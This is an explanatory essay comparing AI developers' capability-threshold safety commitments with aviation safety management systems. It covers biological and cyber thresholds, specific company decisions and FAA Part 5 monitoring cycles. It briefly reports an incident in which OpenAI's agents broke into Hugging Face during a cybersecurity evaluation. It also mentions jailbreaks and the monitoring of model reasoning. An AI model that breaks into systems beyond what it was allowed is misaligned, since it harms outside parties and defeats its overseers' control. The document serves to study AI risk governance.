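# Capability-threshold commitments for frontier AI and the continuous risk cycle of aviation safety management

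## What the two approaches are

Capability-threshold commitments are promises by artificial intelligence (AI) companies that, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, they will have stated safeguards in place before they continue developing the model or release it. A safety management system (SMS) is the set of procedures an airline or aircraft manufacturer uses, for as long as it operates, to look for hazards in its own activities, control the risk and check that the controls work. Both approaches are meant to manage the risk of rare but severe harm. The AI commitments took shape in 2023, and most remain voluntary. International standards on aviation safety management date back to 2001, and US airlines have been legally required to run an SMS since 2018.

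### If-then commitments and frontier safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models close to the limit of what any such model can do. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from generating computer code to answering expert-level science questions. That breadth also creates risk, since knowledge that helps a laboratory technician may help somebody who wants to build a weapon. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

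An if-then commitment is one way to prepare for that problem. In the general form described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or further development if it needs more time to do so. In the usual example, if a model can walk a novice through building a biological weapon, the developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help from it. Karnofsky's fuller version also requires the developer to store the model where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who holds the weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

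The ability in the "if" half is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A capability evaluation is a test that helps the developer judge whether a model has reached that threshold or is getting close. For the weapons example, the ideal experiment would give some novices basic equipment and the model, give others the equipment alone, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers rely on substitutes. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common kind was a set of questions or tasks strictly easier than the dangerous one. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the dangerous task, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

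A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models, usually built around if-then commitments. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All three had been published by September 2024, and by then 16 companies had announced that they would write something similar before the AI summit in France in early 2025. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. They add that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law, but most such initiatives are still voluntary. In most cases, then, a developer is bound to its framework only by its own promise, which it can rewrite.

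Karnofsky's main argument for the design is political. People who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it never can sign the same text, because the first group expects safeguards to arrive quickly and the second expects to do little beyond testing. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he helped develop the idea in 2023 and then privately urged companies to adopt it, but the point holds whoever makes it. However, a commitment of this kind requires nothing beyond further evaluation for a model below the threshold, and it protects only against the dangers named in its "if" condition.

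### Safety management systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets its requirements for an SMS in Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5). The current text, eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, relies mainly on three definitions. A hazard is any object or state of affairs that might foreseeably lead to an aircraft accident or a lesser incident, or play a part in one. Risk is "the composite of predicted severity and likelihood of the potential effect of a hazard". A risk control is "a means to reduce or eliminate the effects of hazards".

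The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the rule that produced the present wording, illustrates how the terms fit together with the example of a worker on an aircraft production line who uses a tool without knowing that it is miscalibrated. The miscalibrated tool is the hazard. The risk depends on how likely the resulting flight-control faults are to cause trouble in the air, and how bad that trouble would be. A better calibration process and more frequent tool inspections are risk controls. The FAA had proposed replacing "foreseeably" in the definition with "potential to", which would have broadened it, but decided against the change.

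An SMS has four components:

- Safety policy is the organisation's written commitment to safety. It sets objectives, and an accountable executive with final authority over operations, money and staff must sign it.
- Safety risk management is the work of describing a system, identifying its hazards, and analysing and controlling their risk.
- Safety assurance is the monitoring, auditing and investigation that test whether the controls work and bring new hazards to light.
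- Safety promotion is training and communication, so that employees know which hazards concern them and why procedures have changed.

The FAA requires all four components. When the US Small Business Administration asked it to spare small firms most of the burden by limiting the airline rule to a few elements, such as incident management, the agency refused. In *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the rule that first required airlines to have these systems, it replied that the limited rule would enact only part of safety assurance and none of the other components. Instead, it let airlines scale the system to their size. A third of the 90 airlines that the rule would have covered at the start of 2012 had ten aeroplanes or fewer, and the FAA did not expect them to build the system that a carrier with 270 would need.

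Aviation already had detailed technical rules when it added safety management systems (SMS). For a long time, regulators and companies improved those rules by investigating accidents and correcting the causes, which they could do only after an accident had happened. This method helped make US airline accidents much rarer by 2015, but the FAA believed that many of the remaining accidents had organisational causes that companies could have found themselves. The agency identified 123 airline accidents between fiscal years 2001 and 2010 with causes that an SMS could have mitigated, having revised its initial count of 172 after public comments.

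That evidence deserves some caution, because the count is a hindsight judgement by the body proposing the rule and "could have mitigated" is a generous test. The FAA's estimated benefits, $205 million to $472 million over ten years, also did not clearly exceed its estimated costs of $224 million, which left out what airlines would spend on fixing the hazards they found. Nine years later, the FAA still described the evidence from participants in its voluntary SMS programme as anecdotal. Aviation adopted the approach largely because regulators, accident investigators and much of the industry had come to agree on it, without anything like a controlled comparison.

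The requirement for a safety management system (SMS) did not replace the older rules. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAA Final Rule Requires Safety Management System for Airlines* (2015), airlines must still comply with technical standards, and FAA inspections and audits continue. The new rule defined what the regulator expects and left each airline to work out how to meet those expectations. AI developers' own frameworks, by contrast, often have no comparable technical regulation beneath them.

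### Who must have an SMS

The duty began with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which has safety management standards that apply from as early as November 2001. In 2006 it adopted a standard under which member states are to require their airlines to have an SMS, and in 2013 it combined provisions from six annexes of its founding convention into Annex 19. From 26 November 2026, Annex 19 will also cover international operators of remotely piloted aircraft, the firms that maintain those aircraft, and certified heliports, according to ICAO's letter to member states, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). The standards bind states conditionally, since a state can notify ICAO that its own rules differ, as the same letter notes. Individual airlines must follow their national law.

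In the United States, the FAA started with a voluntary pilot project in 2007. Congress ordered a mandatory rule for airlines in 2010, the FAA issued it in 2015, and US airlines have needed an SMS since 2018 (FAA, 2024). After the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Congress told the FAA to extend the requirement to manufacturers. The FAA also chose to add charter airlines, commuter airlines and air tour operators. Existing operators in those groups have until 28 May 2027 to comply. The same deadline applies to companies that license their designs to other builders, and to existing manufacturers that both build a product and hold the approval for its design or a licence to use it. An airline must maintain its SMS for as long as it has authority to fly.

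The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, said a mandate mattered because participation in the FAA's voluntary programmes was low despite the agency's promotion of them. One operator declined to join even after the NTSB had recommended it. But a mandate alone does not make operators ready. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* describes an industry survey in which more than a quarter of respondents in helicopter and other vertical aviation were unprepared or had barely started.

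### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the European Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security; only the last, hereafter "the Code", deals with severe risks. Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet these duties, but signing is optional and they may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company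 that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them, for instance by requesting information, seeking access to a model or ordering its recall. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

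### Acting at a threshold and working in a cycle

Under an if-then commitment, a developer applies the heavier safeguards only once a model crosses a capability threshold. Under a safety management system (SMS), the organisation keeps looking for hazards and checking its controls whether or not anything has crossed a threshold, and it uses each finding in the next round of work.

This is only partly accurate, because each design contains some of the other. Under the eCFR text of Part 5, a company must apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one, develops an operating procedure, or discovers a hazard or a control that does not work. It must also have a way to determine when a risk is acceptable, which is a kind of threshold. Safety assurance, by contrast, runs continuously. On the AI side, a developer can learn that a model has crossed a capability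 threshold only by testing repeatedly, and Karnofsky expects it to leave a buffer and act on signs that the threshold is near. The Code deliberately combines the two approaches, with evaluations at points fixed in advance and monitoring after release.

Despite these overlaps, a narrower difference remains in what can trigger action. In another of the FAA's examples, several pilots tell their managers that landings at a particular airport have recently become more difficult. Under an SMS, these reports are enough to start an analysis and a warning to the airport, even though nobody had listed the airport as a danger and no measurement had passed a limit. Under an if-then commitment on its own, a comparable report from an engineer or a user would trigger nothing unless it concerned a capability the developer had already named.

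## How a capability threshold leads to safeguards

A developer writing an if-then commitment starts from a harm that somebody could cause with a future model and works back to the capability that would make the harm feasible. The developer then needs tests for that capability, matching safeguards, and a rule for what to do if the safeguards are not ready in time. Karnofsky goes through these steps for chemical and biological weapons, and the larger company frameworks follow roughly the same order.

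### From a harm scenario to a test

In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI model takes the place of an expert adviser. He reasons that people with the right experience could make certain weapons on a modest budget, without especially hard-to-get materials, and might be able to coach a novice remotely through pictures and video. Few people have this expertise and very few of them would want to use it, but a capable enough model would make it available to anyone. The scenario also depends on factors unrelated to AI, since governments could restrict access to technologies such as DNA synthesis so tightly that good advice would not be enough.

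Choosing scenarios takes a good deal of judgement. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If a developer leaves out a scenario, it sets no threshold and runs no test for it.

The developer then has to describe the ability precisely enough to test for it. Karnofsky imagines a malicious user with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Changing any of these details would move the threshold. Because this user lacks deep expertise, a model that could help only trained virologists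 would stay below it.

Karnofsky also describes two options that come closer to the real task than sets of easier questions do. Researchers can have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. They can also give volunteers a chat line to a human expert who plays a future model, and study the transcripts to learn where advice matters most. From those transcripts they can build quick automated tests, for example by asking a model to find the mistake in a volunteer's half-finished work from a photograph.

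Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. Testers may miss an ability because they prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools, and a model may do well only because it memorised similar tasks during training. Underestimating is more dangerous because the developer may leave out safeguards the model needs. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, although it thought a large underestimate was unlikely.

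An early-warning threshold leaves room for such errors. The developer picks a score below the one that would signal the dangerous ability, so that it can prepare before the model reaches the capability threshold. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, if a model reached the lower score before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. The aim was to keep any model from reaching the capability threshold without safeguards. It is hard to judge how wide the margin should be.

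### From a test result to safeguards

Someone at the company has to decide what the scores mean. A high score on the easier tasks doesn't settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule one out, partly because developers keep finding ways to improve a model after training. The developer therefore needs a rule for handling mixed evidence.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 14 May 2025 allowed the company to release or store a model in two situations. In the first, the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds for the existing safeguards to be enough. In the second, the model had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had put the next set of safeguards in place and had confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stronger. If Anthropic could not show that a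 model was far enough from the threshold, the model had to meet the stricter standard.

Safeguards against biological weapons have to prevent both misuse by ordinary users and theft of the model's weights. Developers can reduce misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and using other AI systems to detect and report them. They can also try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, but they have to do this before a costly training run, and it might weaken the model's broader abilities in chemistry and biology. To test the safeguards, they can ask an outside team to look for jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and accept the safeguards only if the team finds none. For protecting the weights, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on guidelines from RAND, a US research organisation, that match levels of security to kinds of attacker.

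After adding safeguards, the developer still has to judge the remaining risk. The 16 companies that promised frameworks in 2024 also agreed, in a passage that Karnofsky reproduces, to continue developing and deploying a system only if they assessed that its remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. They accepted that in extreme cases this could mean not developing or deploying it at all. Judging the remaining risk is harder than testing for a capability, because the developer must estimate what a determined person could still do despite the safeguards.

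If the safeguards are missing, the developer pauses development or deployment. In Karnofsky's strict example, a company that could not protect a model with the dangerous ability should not even store it, which in practice means stopping further development when warning signs appear. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a similar promise in Anthropic's original policy to pause development and deployment, which the company loosened in February 2026.

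### Why make the safeguards conditional

Strong security and reliable refusals are expensive, and a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon does not need them. Karnofsky's case for conditional commitments starts from this cost. Under such commitments, a developer pays for the safeguards only when the danger is real, and work on models below the threshold continues unaffected. People who expect the danger at very different times can therefore agree to the same commitment.

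How much a developer saves depends on how well its tests separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Most tests are easier than the dangerous task, so a model will usually pass them before it could do real damage, and the gap may be long. A cautious developer will add safeguards once a model passes, because it can no longer easily rule out the danger. That still costs less than protecting every model, and Karnofsky sees a further benefit in the early notice, since a company that expects a dangerous ability in a given number of years can hire security staff and work on preventing jailbreaks in the meantime.

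He also presents voluntary promises as a trial for regulation. In September 2024 he sketched a timetable in which companies would spend one or two years trying out tests and safeguards. Standards bodies and outside auditors would then take a larger part, and governments could regulate based on what had worked, perhaps in as little as two years. Part of this has happened. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

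Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the changes corrected faults, such as an ambiguous sentence. But a company that can revise its own commitments can also weaken them, and Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulators to be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

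Karnofsky accepts that the design does not suit every danger. It works best when the concern is a few discrete catastrophes that can be prevented. When harm builds up through many smaller incidents, he thinks it may be better to notice problems and react to them.

### Capability and likelihood

Crossing a capability threshold shows that a harm has become possible, but not how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues, who define risk much as the FAA does, by likelihood and severity together, warn that emerging practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it. Koessler and co-authors made a related argument in 2024. They held that limiting risk itself would be more principled, for example by requiring that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

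Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on that proposal with a formula. For each way of attacking, the expected harm in a year is

*expected harm* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, added up over all the ways of attacking. If an attack has several steps and all of them must work, *P* is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded.

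Suppose, for example, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at an attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of working. About 31 attempts succeed. If a model makes one step certain, the number rises to about 62. It would also rise to about 62 if the model improved no step but led to twice as many attempts. If the model made one step certain and defenders responded by cutting the chance of success on another step to 10%, only about 12 attempts would succeed, fewer than before the model existed. A capability test on the step that the model made certain would give the same result whether 12 attacks succeeded or 62.

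How a company releases a model also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the weights and remove the protections.

The usual reply is that nobody can yet estimate these quantities well. Koessler and colleagues accepted this. They advised companies to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. The attempt by Anterola and colleagues supports this caution. Their cyberattack analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They describe their own values for success rates,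 attack volumes and release conditions as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to give a number.

A developer can test a model today but cannot count attacks that have not happened, which is a good reason to use capability as the trigger for safeguards. It is a weaker reason to treat a model below the threshold as safe, or one above it as equally dangerous however it is released, as companies often do. Those conclusions require at least a rough estimate of how likely harm is.

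### How three companies define their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Another concerns sabotage by AI systems, and applies once people rely on a system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly do lasting damage.

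Unlike the others, the fourth threshold, automated research, does not depend only on what a model can do in a test. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, measured against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. The doubling refers to progress in models' abilities, so a company whose researchers became twice as productive would not necessarily meet the condition.

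The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. However, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes 2, so it is unclear from this measurement whether the rate of progress had doubled.

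Anthropic declared the threshold met on other grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document, filed on 10 November, in which the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the definition allows for expectation as well as observation. But an outsider would find it hard to check a judgement of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative.

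The same episode shows the difference between crossing a threshold and posing a high risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It named the danger in its 2025 policy but put off defining a threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, although Anterola and colleagues note that it still runs evaluations. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can do something harder,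 such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold, in the September 2025 version of its framework that Anterola and colleagues compare, depends on whether the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

These definitions require different evidence. OpenAI looks at what the model can do. Google DeepMind also has to assess how much worse things would be than in a world without generative AI, which brings it partway to the risk limit that Koessler and co-authors had in mind. Anterola and colleagues conclude that one model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. The same model would cross no cyber threshold at Anthropic. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can audit. They think this is feasible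 for cyber abilities at about OpenAI's High level but not at Critical, which has no counterpart elsewhere.

Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2024 Google DeepMind left safeguards for each level to be decided case by case. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, its own plan includes logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and pursuing ambitious security projects. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include security at roughly the fourth of RAND's levels and controls that even a chief executive could not easily bypass. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to those measures on its own.

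OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a shared capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. Perplexity is only distantly related to any particular harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

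### Three decisions

#### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It first activated the ASL-3 set on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because of concern that the model could help people acquire biological weapons. In one of its tests, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon, and those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

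A good written plan is still some way from a weapon, and Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. However, it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. Its own rule required the heavier safeguards for any model that it could not place far from the threshold, and it called applying them precautionary and provisional.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and the replies in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had planned this in October 2024 as one of four layers, along with access controls for different groups of users, slower and more detailed checks of suspicious exchanges, and a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks. Anthropic also tightened security around the weights, but eight days before the release it had narrowed the range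 of attackers that security had to withstand. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it changed the "then" half of the commitment just before the company had to meet it.

#### OpenAI's High rating in biology, July 2025

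OpenAI made a very similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software for the user. OpenAI's threshold for a High rating in biology was the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The company tested the model on questions about biological threats and on fixing faulty laboratory procedures, and had experts examine its answers.

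OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and treated it as High as a precaution. Its safeguards then included training the model to refuse some requests with both peaceful and harmful uses, monitoring all traffic, and acting against the accounts of users who broke the rules. Neither company had shown that its model had the dangerous capability its threshold described. Both acted because their tests could no longer rule that capability out, which is how an if-then commitment should work if the tests are imperfect. But the public cannot tell whether the tests have only just stopped ruling it out or the model is well past the threshold.

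#### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This threshold concerns the ability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level.

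The wording on cybersecurity is probably firmer partly because testers can get closer to the dangerous act there than in biology. They can have a model attack a realistic system and see whether it gets in, but they can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Even so, the finding is about what Astra can do, and the likelihood of an attack also depends on who has access and what the safeguards stop.

OpenAI had begun strengthening those safeguards before it confirmed the rating. It worked on securing the environments in which it trains and tests models, monitoring the reasoning models write out as they work, and researching how to keep models to their instructions. It was also responding to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the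 Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself.

The April 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. A developer can specify safeguards much faster than it can show that they work, so the rule's effect depends a good deal on how strictly OpenAI reads it. OpenAI soon had another model at the same level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on 27 October that the company had released Terra to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers at half the price of the model it replaced. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra, which now had to work for a much cheaper model.

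## How an aviation safety management system runs

A control that works today may fail when conditions change. Airlines constantly change their aircraft, routes, schedules and crews, so Part 5 requires them to keep checking their controls and to analyse the risk again when they find a weak one. An airline studies part of its operation, controls the hazards it finds, monitors the results, and uses what it learns to start the cycle again.

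Unstable approaches illustrate this cycle well. An aircraft coming in to land should reach a set height above the runway, often 1,000 feet, on the right path, at the right speed, and with its flaps and landing gear in position. If it is still too high or too fast then, the approach is unstable. Pilots usually land safely anyway, but the aircraft is more likely to touch down hard or run off the end of the runway. An unstable approach is a precursor, a minor event that tends to come before a serious accident, and it fits Part 5's definition of a hazard. The airline in this example and all its figures are invented, but the duties come from the eCFR text of Part 5.

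### From a new route to a control

Suppose the airline plans flights to an airport in a valley, where aircraft have to descend steeply. It needs a new landing procedure for the route. A company must carry out safety risk management whenever it develops a procedure, so the airline has to do this even if it has no evidence that the route is dangerous.

It begins by analysing the system. The analysis has to cover the system's purpose, operating environment and procedures, the people, equipment and facilities it needs, and its interfaces, which are the points where it depends on others. On this route the interfaces matter most, because air traffic controllers decide when an aircraft may start to descend. Pilots who know the area tell the airline's analysts that controllers often keep arriving aircraft high to separate them from other traffic. A crew that gets permission late has to lose height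 quickly and may pass the 1,000-foot point too fast.

The airline then assesses the risk against its own standard of what is acceptable, since Part 5 sets no numerical limit. But the airline must specify which levels of management may accept a risk, so that a local supervisor cannot quietly accept one.

Suppose the airline decides that the risk is too high without further controls and proposes two. Crews will discuss the steep descent before they begin it, and any crew whose approach is unstable at 1,000 feet must abandon the landing, climb away and try again (a go-around). Before putting these controls into effect, the airline must evaluate whether the risk would be acceptable with them. A careful evaluation would include the risks of the go-around itself, since it sends an aircraft back into busy airspace between mountains.

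The airline cannot change how controllers work, but it must tell them about the hazard. Since 2024, a company that finds a hazard in its operating environment has had to notify any outside party that contributes to the safety of its services and, as far as the company knows, could address the hazard. It must keep a record of the notice for at least 24 months, and the results of its risk analysis for as long as the risk control remains relevant.

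### Eight sources of information

Once the flights begin, the company moves to safety assurance. Part 5 requires it to gather information in at least eight ways. The table shows what each might reveal about unstable approaches on the new route.

| Required source | What the airline might learn |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of operational processes | Recorded flight data show the height and speed of each approach |
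| Monitoring of the operating environment for changes | The airport has altered its arrival routes |
| Audits of processes and systems | Some crews started flying the route without the planned training |
| Evaluations of the SMS and of operational processes | Pilots' reports take two months to reach the analysts |
| Investigations of incidents and accidents | A hard landing followed a late descent |
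| Investigations of possible breaches of regulations or of the company's own controls | A crew landed from an unstable approach instead of going around |
| Confidential employee reports | Pilots feel pressure to land because a go-around delays the next flight |
| Investigations of hazard warnings from outside | Another airline has met strong gusts in the valley |

Each source fills gaps in the others. Flight data can cover every approach but doesn't show why a crew was late. A pilot's report may explain why, but the airline receives only the reports that people are willing to write. Part 5 therefore requires a system that lets employees report hazards and suggest solutions without fear of reprisal.

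The 2013 edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* describes a model reporting system. A manager reads every report, contacts the reporter if anything is unclear, and removes identifying details before entering the report in a database. The manager aims to finish within ten working days and gives priority to urgent threats. Anyone the manager consults sees only the de-identified version.

The FAA usually sees these reports only if it asks for information, but a company that both holds the approval for an aircraft, engine or propeller design and builds the product must send the FAA a summary of its confidential reports every six months. A business in which one pilot performs every safety-related function does not need a confidential reporting system, because the same person would file and read every report.

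### When a rising rate raises an alert

The airline must also decide when a change in its figures deserves attention. The number of unstable approaches varies from month to month even when nothing important has changed. Part 5 requires companies to analyse their data but contains no statistical test. ICAO's 2013 manual offers one, based on a safety performance indicator, which is a rate the company tracks over time.

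The company starts with the previous year's monthly rates. It calculates their average, *μ*, and their standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how far the rates typically lie from the average:

*σ* = √( Σ(*x* − *μ*)² / *N* )

Here *x* is each month's rate and *N* is the number of months. The company then draws three lines on its chart for the new year, at one, two and three standard deviations above the average. An alert follows if any of these conditions is met:

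- one month is above the three-standard-deviation line;
- two months in a row are above the two-standard-deviation line;
- three months in a row are above the one-standard-deviation line.

Suppose that last year the invented airline had 3.5 unstable approaches per 1,000 in six of the months and 4.5 per 1,000 in the other six. The average is 4.0. Every month differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the lines are at 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. This year the rates for the first three months are 4.6, 4.7 and 4.6. None of them is near the second line, but all three are above 4.5, so the third month raises an alert.

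At 20,000 approaches a month, the airline would have gone from an average of 80 unstable approaches a month to 92, 94 and 92 over three months. A manager looking at any one of those months could reasonably attribute the increase to chance. If monthly rates varied randomly around an unchanged average, following a normal distribution, about one month in six would be above the first line. Any three consecutive months would all be above it only about once in 250 times, so the run is worth investigating.

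Even in years when nothing had changed, the three conditions together would raise at least one false alarm about one year in twenty, under the same assumptions. The real figure would probably be higher, because the airline has only twelve months to estimate its average and standard deviation from.

The test works less well for rare events. The manual's example is an imaginary carrier, Alpha Airline, that averages 0.21 reportable incidents per 1,000 flight hours, with lines at 0.39, 0.56 and 0.73. Two incidents in March, over 3,482 hours, bring the rate to 0.57, just above the second line. April has no incidents, so there is no alert. A third incident in March would have raised an alert immediately. Because a single incident can decide whether there is an alert, the rate gives little reliable warning, which is a good reason to track common precursors as well as serious events.

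Another limitation is that the method compares a company only with its own past. An airline whose rates swing widely from month to month gets higher lines. If the invented airline's standard deviation had been 1.0, its first line would have been at 5.0 and the same three months would have raised no alert. The manual also recommends recalculating the lines each year, so if rates worsen slowly, the lines can rise with them. Targets offer some protection. In the manual's example, the company aims for an average 5% below the previous year's, a target that a slowly worsening airline would keep missing.

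#### Which edition contains the rule

The three conditions come from the third edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*, which the fourth edition (2018) replaced entirely. ICAO planned a fifth edition for late 2025, but its website still listed the fourth in July 2026.

In the fourth edition, ICAO keeps the method of adding standard deviations to an average but describes it as one way of setting a "trigger", without listing the three conditions. It also notes that Annex 19 does not require a trigger for every indicator. The rule about three months in a row is therefore a worked example from superseded guidance and was never a legal requirement. Some regulators still use a similar approach. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025) contains sample tables for airlines with columns for alert levels and targets, much like those in the third edition.

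ICAO also became more cautious about where to use triggers. The 2018 edition explains that they were designed for purely technical systems, such as engine monitoring, which produce large amounts of reliable data. ICAO considers them less reliable when people interact with the technology, because human behaviour is harder to measure. Unstable approaches fall in between, because equipment on the aircraft can record speed and height precisely, but crews and controllers largely determine both.

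### From the alert back to risk management

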